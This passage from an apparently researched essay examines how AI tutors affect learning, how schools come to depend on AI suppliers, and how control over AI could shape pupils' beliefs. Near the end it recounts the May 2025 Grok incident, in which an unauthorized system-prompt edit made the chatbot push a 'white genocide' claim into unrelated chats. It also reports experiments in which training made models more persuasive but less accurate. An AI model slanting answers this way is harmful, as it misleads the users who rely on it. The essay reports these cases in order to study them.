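Some of the more optimistic evidence was wrong. In 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan combined many studies of ChatGPT and reported a very large average benefit of 0.867 SD, but the journal later retracted their paper. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) describes problems with how they had counted and weighted the studies, and critics said they had overstated the benefit. Contractor and Reyes calculated a much smaller average gain, 0.19 SD, from 14 other experiments. That average combines results from specially designed tutors and ordinary chatbots, so a parent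 can infer little from it about a teenager using a chatbot alone on a phone.

### Learning less or becoming unable to learn

Most of these experiments measure how much people learned about one topic. The argument about power depends on a stronger claim, that people lose the ability to learn without AI. A pupil who does worse on an algebra test after studying with AI may still be able to learn algebra from a book.

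To test that, researchers could have one group learn with AI for a year and another without it. They would then give both groups a textbook on a new subject, with no AI, and compare how much they learned. None of the trials above did this.

Two findings come closer to showing that AI leaves learners less able to do without it. Rismanchian and colleagues describe three experiments by another team in which people did better at maths and reading with AI, but then gave up sooner and did worse on tasks without it. The second finding is from China, where the exam losses grew for about six months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils who had missed earlier material found it harder to take in what came next. The pupils may also have become better at getting AI to do their homework, which would produce the same pattern.

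### Cognitive surrender

People can also have a skill and not use it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both one's intuition and reasoning.

Researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not, together,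 remove the effect.

"Surrender" is a rather harsh word for some of this behaviour, since it can be sensible to trust an assistant that is usually right, especially on a puzzle that matters little. The experiments show that people often miss mistakes they could have caught, which would also help a supplier that inserted mistakes deliberately. They did not test whether people became worse at such puzzles afterwards.

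### Who loses most, and whether skill comes back

The evidence on which learners lose most is inconsistent. In China, younger pupils, boys and high achievers lost most. In Maryland, the estimated losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already better at maths gained more. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no average effect on exam scores, but students who pasted more of their practice questions into the chatbot did worse. Women with high grades pasted the least and performed best.

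High achievers may benefit more when they study with AI but lose more when they stop studying. That would reconcile some of these results, though no single trial has tested it. The Stanford reviewers say there is still little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between rich and poor pupils.

Teachers may be affected too. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 193 Turkish teachers either received an AI assistant for a semester or worked as usual. Teachers with the assistant mostly used it to produce materials, which they hardly revised. Their pupils became less motivated, and exam scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers, though not on average. The trial did not test how well the teachers could plan lessons alone afterwards, which would affect whether a school could go back to teaching without AI.

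None of these studies retested people after several months without AI, so nobody knows how quickly the losses would fade. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, which should help an adult who could write essays before chatbots existed. But a fifteen-year-old who never learned to write one has no skill to recover, and her teachers may have moved on to other work.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the loss after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Pupils may have learned to use AI better, or teachers may have changed the work they set.

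### Which skills are worth keeping?

If AI does something well and cheaply, losing the skill may be a fair exchange for the time saved. Few people, for example, regret that they can't saddle a horse.

Anthropic argues in its summary of the programming trial that people will still need skills to catch errors and oversee AI. Shen and Tamkin think programmers will have less need to remember exact commands but will still need to read code, find faults and understand the ideas behind it. The argument for keeping these skills weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes.

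The worry about power applies even if AI makes no mistakes, because the owner of an accurate AI history tutor can later change what it teaches. The skills most worth keeping are those that would let people notice the change, such as reading old documents and comparing two accounts of the same event. Long division matters less for this purpose, since anyone can check one calculator against another.

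Not everybody needs every skill. Most people can't test their drinking water, but they are fairly safe if enough chemists can and the public listens to them. Similarly, a country might need only some historians and teachers who can work without AI. But pupils would still have to know enough to follow the experts' objections, and those who go on to become historians would have to learn to work without AI.

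### Better tutors and unaided exams

The Turkish trial suggests a remedy, which is to have the tutor give hints instead of answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards this or other active ways of using AI, and four of the six improved later test scores.

But hints are not always better. Walker and colleagues report that, in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better than those who first got encouragement and hints. This fits the evidence that novices learn well from worked examples. The quality of the hints may also matter, since teachers helped write the ones used in Turkey. Pupils can also get around a tutor that withholds answers by opening an ordinary chatbot.

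Unaided exams are harder to get round, and they can show a school that something has gone wrong even when the homework looks excellent. But they don't prevent the loss. The Chinese pupils sat closed-book exams every month, with a college place eventually at stake, and most still let AI do their homework. A school therefore also has to change how pupils practise. It could, for example, have them do more written work in class and stop giving marks for work done at home.

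Exams may also correct pupils' beliefs about AI. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the real effect of 3.9.

Some school systems have restricted AI instead. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, reports that in September 2026 New York City barred elementary and middle-school pupils from using AI tools for a year, and that Los Angeles restricted them for pupils of all ages. A Microsoft executive also conceded that AI can hold pupils back when schools use it "in a casual way". These restrictions protect practice in the classroom but not homework, where the Chinese losses seem to have arisen.

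### Needing AI and needing one company's AI

AI could weaken pupils' skills without giving any one company power over them. The Chinese pupils used Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen, which come from five different firms. A pupil who can no longer answer a geography question alone could ask any of them. She becomes a customer of the industry as a whole, much as Illich feared, but no single firm can dictate terms to her while she can easily use another. One firm would gain that power only if something kept her from switching, such as her school's contract.

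## How schools and governments come to rely on a few suppliers

School systems usually come to depend on one company gradually, without deciding to. They accept a cheap or free product, teachers learn to use it, and records and lessons move onto it. If the supplier later raises the price or changes the terms, switching may cost more than the schools ever paid for the product.

### Apple, Google and Code.org

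Natasha Singer, who has covered school technology for The New York Times for more than a decade, traces this pattern in her 2026 book *Coding Kids*. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Natasha Singer Details Tech’s Grip on Public Schools*, that Steve Jobs promised in the 1980s that Apple computers would make pupils more creative and teach them job skills. Google made similar promises in the 2010s about Chromebooks, cheap laptops that rely on its online services.

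In 1983, with the help of a state tax break, Apple gave a free computer to each of about 9,000 California schools. One computer could not do much for a whole school, and a school that wanted a second had a reason to buy another Apple.

Google supplied schools with both laptops and accounts. Singer reported in 2017 that Chromebooks made up 58% of the mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2016, up from less than 1% in 2012. Google had won over teachers and administrators, who recommended its products to other schools, and it gave schools Gmail and Docs for free. A district that uses these services keeps its essays, class lists and messages in Google's systems, so buying another firm's laptops replaces only part of what Google provides. Some schools also encouraged students who were leaving to copy their work into personal Google accounts.

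Code.org, a Seattle non-profit, tried to change what schools teach. Singer thinks its founders meant well, but they also knew that technology firms were competing for programmers. In 2013 they released a video, *What Most Schools Don't Teach*, starring Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. By 2017, Singer reported, Code.org had raised more than $60 million, much of it from technology firms and their executives, and had helped persuade about two dozen states to change their education laws or policies.

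A law that requires coding lessons doesn't require any particular firm's product, but schools that suddenly have to teach a new subject need lesson plans, software and trained teachers. The firms that wanted the subject taught can offer these for free. The campaign has since expanded to AI. In May 2025 more than 250 chief executives signed an open letter, backed by Code.org, in favour of teaching computer science and AI in schools.

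AI firms have also copied the free offers. In November 2025 OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free for American schoolteachers until June 2027, which gives them time to build lessons around it before anyone has to pay. Google could rely on the accounts it already had. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company switched on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its platform for setting and collecting work. Previously, only students aged 18 or over could have Gemini switched on there.

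Singer argued in an August 2026 article that "a handful of giants" had influenced nearly every stage of schooling. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, comments on the article in *How Big Tech Captured American Schools* (2026). He agrees that technology firms market themselves through schools but thinks it misleading to single them out. Singer's article suggested that parents would object if Exxon Mobil wrote the environmental science curriculum or Purdue Pharma trained biology teachers. Downes replies that such things do happen, and links to examples of oil companies in climate education, corporate money in medical schools and Campbell's in cookery.

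He is right that this kind of influence is old, which is a reason to have rules for all corporate sponsors, not just AI firms. But the supplier of an AI tutor can change it after schools have started using it, which an oil company cannot do with a booklet that schools already have.

### A teachers' academy paid for by AI firms

Vendors also pay for teacher training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three AI firms. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million, both over five years, and Anthropic pledged $500,000 for the first year. The academy aimed to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about a tenth of the American total. That is less than $60 a teacher, which could cover an introduction to a product but not much study of how pupils learn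 with it.

The union wanted teachers to help decide how schools use AI, and training gives them a better chance of doing so. But gifts can influence people without their noticing. A 2016 study by Colette DeJong and colleagues found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had not, though some of them may have liked the drug already. Researchers could study the academy similarly by comparing the products its graduates choose with those chosen by teachers who trained elsewhere.

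### California State University and OpenAI

California State University (CSU) has OpenAI's largest contract with a higher education institution. According to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), CSU signed its first contract with the company, for $17 million over 18 months, without competitive bidding. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $13 million a year for another three years of ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities.

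LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* gives enough detail to calculate what California State University (CSU) pays per person. The University of California (UC), a separate system, made a deal with OpenAI in November 2026. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) puts the cost at $1.2 million a year, and Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) counts 300,000 students and 265,000 staff.

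| Buyer and period | People covered | Price | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.9 million | $95 |
| CSU, July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $30 |
| CSU, three years from July 2026 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $19 |
| UC, one year from December 2026 | 565,000 | $1.2 million | $2 |

CSU's price per person fell by about a third at renewal, though OpenAI should have been able to raise it if CSU were badly locked in. The UC deal weakens this evidence against lock-in. CSU had said in May that its price was far below what any other vendor offered, but six months later OpenAI charged UC about a ninth as much per person. The two contracts may not include the same amount of use, but OpenAI may have charged CSU more because it expected CSU to stay.

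OpenAI can change the model that CSU's students use, though the university decides who gets an account. The Orion, a student newspaper at CSU's Chico campus, reports that the original agreement barred OpenAI from training models on anything users typed or uploaded. The university does not routinely monitor conversations, but it can examine detailed usage records for legal, disciplinary or security reasons, and would normally tell the people concerned.

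CSU can cancel each year with advance notice, which also gives it a chance to ask for UC's price. It could probably manage without the product, since only about 47% of staff and students have activated their accounts since the first contract, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026). That is roughly 250,000 people, so CSU pays about $52 a year for each person who has activated an account. Leaving would be harder for the staff on 63 faculty-led projects that use AI to redesign teaching. Students can now keep their accounts for up to a year after graduation, and by then they may have enough saved work to want their own subscription.

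People inside CSU have less say than CSU itself. Local News Matters (2026) reports that faculty delivered a petition against the contract in January 2026, when the system faced $144 million in cuts, but the university still renewed it. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) describes a student protest at San Diego State in October. But CSU's advisory committee on generative AI had unanimously recommended renewal. Lecturers don't have to use the product, and some supported the deal because it protects data better than students' personal accounts do. Many students were already using ChatGPT; 84% of respondents to a 2025 survey of CSU students said they used it.

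### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia negotiated more carefully. The state and private companies set up a foundation in 2025 to run AI Leap, a programme for upper secondary schools. According to Apolitical, schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal lessons until the law changed in December 2025, so pupils got access in late January 2026, several months after their teachers. By March, 71% of teachers had activated their ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, reported in November that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools.

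The foundation worked with OpenAI on an app for pupils. Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes a pupil who asks the app about the chemical properties of metals and does not get a direct answer. Estonia could therefore decide how the app should teach, but OpenAI controls the underlying model and could change it in ways that affect every lesson that uses the app.

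The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonia's agreements bar OpenAI and Google from training their models on students' data and require them to keep the programme's data in agreed data centres. Estonia also looked for a European supplier, but found that the French firm Mistral could not yet offer what it wanted. It has left its list of partners open and says it will negotiate with any European firm whose model meets its criteria.

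Having two suppliers makes it easier to leave one, but Estonia's teachers do not use them equally. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of nearly 800 teachers in the programme, which found that 95% had used AI at work. Most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini. If Estonia dropped OpenAI, it would have to adapt the pupils' app to another model and help many teachers change their habits.

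AI Leap also commissioned an independent assessment from the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu. The assessment lists 12 risks, including price rises, service failure, and "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside firm teaches values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Concern about value drift also shows that the state wants some control over content. The assessment warns that an app built on Estonia's own infrastructure could be worse and less secure than one that uses a foreign cloud service.

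Estonian companies have a different kind of influence. According to Ülemiste City, a business district in Tallinn whose owner gave €3,700, the state covers half of the budget and continues to pay only if the private sector considers the programme necessary and contributes its share. This condition guards against funding a programme that nobody values, but it also lets donors end one that teachers and pupils want to keep.

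The agreements also cover only the official app, so a pupil who does her homework with an ordinary chatbot gets none of the protection that the government negotiated. About 90% of upper secondary students had already used AI for learning by early 2024, and ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported before the launch that students did not want to use the official app.

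### El Salvador and xAI

El Salvador made a larger commitment on vaguer terms. In December 2025 President Nayib Bukele and xAI, Elon Musk's company, announced that xAI's Grok chatbot would tutor more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later said the schools had received Grok for free. Her firm has invested in xAI, so she had reason to present the deal favourably.

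xAI runs Grok and can change what it says. The December announcement gave no details of where pupils' conversations would be stored or whether xAI could train on them, though the partners did plan to develop new datasets together. Nor did it set out how either side could leave. A government that pays nothing can stop using Grok without losing money, but it also has no payments to withhold if the service gets worse, and xAI could start charging once the schools had come to rely on it.

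The deal also has fewer outside checks than Estonia's. Bukele's party holds nearly all the seats in El Salvador's legislature, which abolished presidential term limits in 2025. If the president and xAI agreed to change what Grok taught, few people could stop them.

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador says that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors reached the level of Germany and Sweden on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, according to *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026). *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) describes a programme of virtual tutors, backed by the World Bank, that started in ten schools in 2024, has reached 1,000 and is meant to reach about 500,000 students. The programme began before the xAI deal, so its results cannot simply be credited to Grok.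 Graterol notes in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”* that the pilot also combined the technology with teacher training and new teaching methods. Without similar schools that had the training but no AI, nobody can say how much the tutors added.

The World Bank's involvement may help El Salvador remain able to choose other suppliers. The bank normally expects borrowers to buy through open competition, which did not happen when xAI offered Grok directly to the president.

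### Poorer schools

Free AI is most useful to schools that lack teachers, and these schools may also find it hardest to give up. A poor school might use an AI tutor because it cannot find a physics teacher. If the supplier then changes the terms, its pupils have nobody else to teach them physics, whereas a wealthy school that used the tutor alongside a physics teacher would still have the teacher.

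Poorer schools are also less prepared to judge the AI products they are offered. A survey by the research organisation RAND found that by autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty American school districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. The gap may have changed since then. If vendors now provide the missing training through free courses, schools with little independent advice will rely mostly on the companies selling to them.

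But refusing the product can also hurt poorer students. CSU justified its contract partly because some students were paying for better AI while others used free versions. If a university cancels its contract, richer students can still pay for the better versions themselves. The university could avoid this by giving students access to several products or by running a good open-weight model itself.

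### New York, Los Angeles and Google

The restrictions on students' use of AI in autumn 2026 tested whether large buyers could refuse AI suppliers' products. New York City, which has roughly 900,000 pupils, introduced its restrictions first, on 1 September, after a campaign by parents. Los Angeles, which has about 400,000, followed within days. Both decisions made national news.

On 3 November Google announced that administrators would have to turn Gemini on for pupils, where previously it had been on by default. But schools that declined Google's AI tools would also lose access to its search engine. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* gives January as the starting date. Google said it wanted schools to have control over AI. Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused it of using "its search monopoly to coerce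 schools into adopting AI".

Google could make this threat because it supplies schools with so many products. A school can easily switch search engines, but replacing its Chromebooks and Google accounts would take far longer. The two cities together also account for less than 1% of the 150 million students and teachers who use Google Classroom worldwide, so a split would harm Google less than it would harm them, though other districts might follow their example.

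The districts resisted at first. Los Angeles disabled the AI summaries in Google search results on school devices, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). The same article reports that some districts were considering dropping all Google products unless the company gave them a permanent way to avoid the AI. Keierleber adds that 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

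These cities have shown that a large district can keep AI away from its pupils, at least for a while, but not yet that it can leave Google. They refused AI early, before their schools had cut teaching posts or rebuilt courses around it, and the same decision could be much harder in 2032. A district with 2,000 pupils would have less influence even now, though it can benefit when a larger one wins better terms.

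### Rivals and open-weight models

Competition among AI firms is strong. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI offered Californian state agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user and half-price usage, months after Anthropic had made a similar deal for Claude. CSU's AI tools include ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, though not every campus has all of them.

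Low prices today are weak evidence about prices in ten years, because firms may be selling cheaply to win customers they hope to keep, and some may later merge or leave the education market.

Open-weight models give schools another way to avoid relying on a few suppliers. The best of them are only some months behind the leading commercial models, a gap that hardly matters for explaining photosynthesis or the American Civil War. A school that runs its own copy also knows that the model will not change unexpectedly. If the history pupil's district had run its own copy, the firm that made the model could not have moved slavery down the list of causes without the district's knowledge.

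Schools that want an alternative to outside AI suppliers still need someone to run the model. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that UC and California's community colleges are discussing whether to expand their own AI alternatives to save money and protect data. They could build on CENIC AIR, a shared network that the San Diego Supercomputer Center helps run (SDSC, 2026). Colleges own the machines, and specialists operate them together. In March 2026 the network had 1,044 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at more than 20 campuses.

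Suppose that a large model needs roughly eight processors and can hold 100 conversations at once. If researchers used the network for nothing else, it could run 130 copies and serve 13,000 people at a time, fewer than 3% of CSU's students. That might be enough on an ordinary day but not just before exams. With smaller models, the network could serve more people. Even a limited public service would help the colleges bargain with suppliers, because they could keep essential courses running while they switched from one to another.

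### Contracts and records that make leaving easier

Schools can make it easier to change suppliers by preparing before they need to. Standards already exist for moving class lists, grades and course materials between educational systems. Schools that use AI tutors have other records worth keeping, such as a pupil's conversations with the tutor, the tutor's notes on what she finds difficult, and the instructions her teacher wrote for it. A contract should require the supplier to hand these over in a form that another product can read. In *ChatGPT Education*, the University of Tartu advises users of its AI service to back up important material elsewhere because it may not always remain accessible.

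Portable records also create a privacy problem. A file that describes years of a child's mistakes would help a new tutor, but it could embarrass the child if it leaked. Schools could let families delete the conversations and transfer only what the new tutor needs.

In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to ten principles drafted by the AFT, which districts can add to their existing contracts. Keierleber reports that they ban the use of student or teacher data to train AI models, prohibit companion-style chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and require notice of a data breach within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Anthropic later adopted the same principles. Both firms also fund the AFT's academy, but the union still got them to accept these conditions.

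Microsoft's 2 December guidance explains to parents how schools use its AI and what controls teachers have. It may help parents ask better questions, but the enforceable promises are in the September document. About two dozen of the roughly 13,000 US school districts had expressed interest by then. Kelly Clancy, a parent who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because she thought they did too little about the effects of AI on learning and well-being.

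They also deal mainly with data and safety, and don't limit a supplier's other sources of power. A right to cancel after a breach does not help a district whose supplier doubles its price or rewrites its history lessons without breaching the contract. The district would need the right to leave without proving fault, as CSU has, and advance notice of important changes to the AI. It could also ask to keep using the old version until the end of the school year.

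Competitive bidding would also help, especially if districts bought together and published what they paid. CSU might have got a lower price by buying jointly with UC, another public university system in California. But one contract for all of California would give the winning firm more pupils to influence, so the state could negotiate common terms with several firms and let each district choose.

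A district may have a contractual right to leave its AI supplier but be unable to do so in practice. It could test whether it could leave by having a few schools use a second supplier, or no AI, for a month each year. If teachers could not find their lessons or pupils could not do the work, the district would find out while it still had time to fix the problem.

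## How far control over teaching changes what people believe

Whoever controls an AI tutor can change its lessons, but this gives them little power if pupils don't believe what it teaches. Governments have tried to shape pupils' views for more than two centuries, so evidence on this long predates chatbots. Official teaching often changes political opinions, though usually by a modest amount and sometimes in the opposite direction from what the government intended.

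### Why states built primary schools

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that European and Latin American states built mass primary schooling chiefly to teach poor children to obey. Most children in both regions were in school before their countries became democracies, so voter demand alone does not explain why states built the schools. Her 2022 article on the same argument, *Education or Indoctrination?*, quotes Frederick II of Prussia, whose school system many countries copied. Frederick wanted village children to learn religion and morals, but feared that if they learned "too much, they rush off to the cities".

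To test the argument, Paglayan collected enrolment figures for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015 and compared countries that had a civil war with countries that had not yet had one. Before the wars, enrolment followed similar trends in both groups. In the twelve countries that fought their war under a non-democratic government, about 20% of children were in primary school before the war. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than would be predicted from the comparison countries. Banking crises had no such effect, which suggests that governments were responding to disorder rather than to crises in general.

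In Chile, the president presented mass schooling as a response to rebellion. In 1859 radical liberals in the mining province of Atacama led an uprising whose fighters at first outnumbered the government's forces four to one. President Manuel Montt had mentioned primary schools only briefly in his speeches to Congress in the previous two years, but a month after the war he blamed the disorder on the ignorance and "evil passions" of the masses and told Congress that a system of common schools was its most urgent task. Congress passed a national education law in 1860, and the government then added schools fastest in Atacama. The new schools taught Catholic doctrine, so the government was probably not trying to please the rebels, who had wanted the Church out of public affairs. Children read in their textbooks that "if you are a subject, you must obey and behave well".

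Freire's theory left it unclear whether anyone had intended schools to make people passive. These speeches show that some rulers did, but not that it worked, and Paglayan leaves that question open. Chile had another civil war in 1891, but it began as a quarrel between the president and Congress. The statistics also have limits. Another event around the time of the wars could have raised enrolment, and enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children.

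Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, objects that the book treats teachers as functionaries who passed on whatever the state decided. In the Austro-Hungarian Empire, for example, Czech-language schools helped revive Czech culture alongside the official system. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* asks whether some protests threaten rules that everybody needs, not just the people in power. Teaching children not to settle political arguments with guns may suit the government and also benefit the children.

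In *Mass Education Was Designed to Quash Critical Thinking*, Girardot asked Paglayan about AI. Paglayan replied that pupils who memorise and repeat what a teacher says give up their power to think for themselves, and that with AI they give it to an algorithm instead of a person. That change matters a great deal to anyone who wants to control lessons, because an AI supplier could reach every classroom it serves in a single afternoon, whereas Chile's government had to train teachers, appoint inspectors and distribute textbooks, and the biggest increase in Atacama's schools came five years after the rebellion.

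### The Chinese textbook reform

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new high school textbooks province by province, with the stated aim of forming "a correct worldview" in students. This gave researchers a good way to measure whether official teaching works. In each province, the last students to start high school before the change used the old politics textbooks for all three years, and those who started a year later used the new ones. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students in 2013 and compared these two year groups. They used provinces whose textbooks had not changed in those years to allow for other differences between older and younger students.

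The new politics textbooks contained much more about voting and the rule of law. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. But the new books also taught that political participation becomes disorderly without the Communist Party's leadership, and that markets need a strong state. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and rated China as more democratic. They were also more doubtful about free markets and unrestricted democracy. These opinions typically moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD). Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not just made students more trusting overall.

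Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, which measure how many of the people who could have changed their minds did so:

persuasion rate = rise in the share who hold a belief ÷ share who would not have held it anyway

Suppose that 60% of students would have trusted the courts anyway, and the new books raised this to 63.2%. The books would have persuaded 3.2 of the remaining 40 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 8%. The median rate across the survey questions was also 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. An earlier study of American voters put the rate for Fox News at about 3% to 8%.

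These students could find other views on the internet, and the Party had been open about its aims. The study found no clear evidence that students who followed foreign media were less affected. Students also reported that their teachers taught in much the same way under both curricula. Freire thought the daily routine of a classroom mattered more than whether the lesson was true, but here opinions changed with the content while the routine stayed much the same.

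Peking University students are not typical. The estimates could be too high because these students had learned their textbooks unusually well, or too low because they have a reputation for liberal views. Only 18.6% of undergraduates answered the survey. When the researchers later questioned 347 who had not, the results pointed the same way on 8 of 12 measures. Some students may have given politically safe answers. But they answered in private, and 65% rated their trust in local government at or below the midpoint of the scale, which would be surprising if they were afraid to criticise it.

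The effects on behaviour were weaker. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity did not differ significantly. Cantoni and colleagues noted that in a separate survey of Chinese adults, people who trusted local officials more were less likely to join protests or refuse to pay taxes. If the link is causal, the new books would make students about 15% to 20% less likely to do either. That is a strong assumption, because people who trust officials may have less to protest about.

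The study compares one official curriculum with another, so it does not measure the full effect of Chinese schooling on political opinion. The comparison makes the study more useful for thinking about AI, because a supplier that revised an AI tutor would also change the content of something pupils already used.

### Lessons that failed

The same textbooks failed on other subjects. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but their views moved slightly the other way, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. The books also had no significant effect on whether students saw themselves as Chinese first or as citizens of the world.

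American schools provide a clearer case of backlash. After the First World War, several states banned German from elementary schools, partly to make German-American children more like other Americans. The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka found that children affected by the bans in Ohio and Indiana grew up more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their own children German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War.

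In 1980 and 1981, about ten million people in Poland joined Solidarity, a trade union independent of the government, even though Communists had run the country's schools for more than thirty years. Schooling may have made some Poles more loyal to the government than they would otherwise have been, but it did not prevent a mass movement.

Polish workers could compare what they had been taught with the queues outside the shops, and German-American children went home to parents for whom the law was an insult to their language. A twenty-year-old at Peking University had probably dealt with few courts or provincial officials, so had little experience to compare with the textbook. If this explains the difference, official teaching works best on subjects that pupils know mainly from school, such as the American Civil War for many fourteen-year-olds.

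### The Grok incident

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process.

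xAI had offered much the same explanation in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. On that occasion Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If the company's account is right, one employee could change what Grok told everyone who used it on X. The Truthout essay had worried that AI would shorten the chain of people who must cooperate with an unjust order, and here the chain may have been one person long.

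Users noticed the May edit within hours because the answers were absurd. If Grok had instead given slanted answers only to people who asked about South African land reform, the change might have lasted much longer.

### When a government sets the answers

A government can order every supplier to make such changes. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets out how firms should check their models. A firm needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. At least 500 more must cover subjects the model should discuss, such as Chinese history and culture. The model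 may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a firm can't comply by making it refuse everything political.

In research published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Some of this gap may come from training on censored Chinese websites rather than from changes the firms made to the models afterwards, but a pupil would get the same refusal in either case.

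The Chinese pupils whose exam results fell after they started using AI could choose products from five firms, but all five firms had to follow the same rules. Switching products would not have given them a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

A government's control over what an AI model teaches is weaker abroad when the developer releases the model's weights. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. A school in Ohio could use that copy, but a Chinese company could not lawfully offer it to the public.

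Democratic governments can influence AI models' answers through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. The order does not cover schools or private users, but a supplier that prefers to maintain one model might apply the government's terms to all its customers.

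### Experiments on persuasion

Chatbots can change adults' minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and telling them how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. A supplier controls both. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

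In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to research British policy questions and argue about them by text. AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, seemingly because it wrote so much more. AI averaged 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could barely tell when a claim was false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

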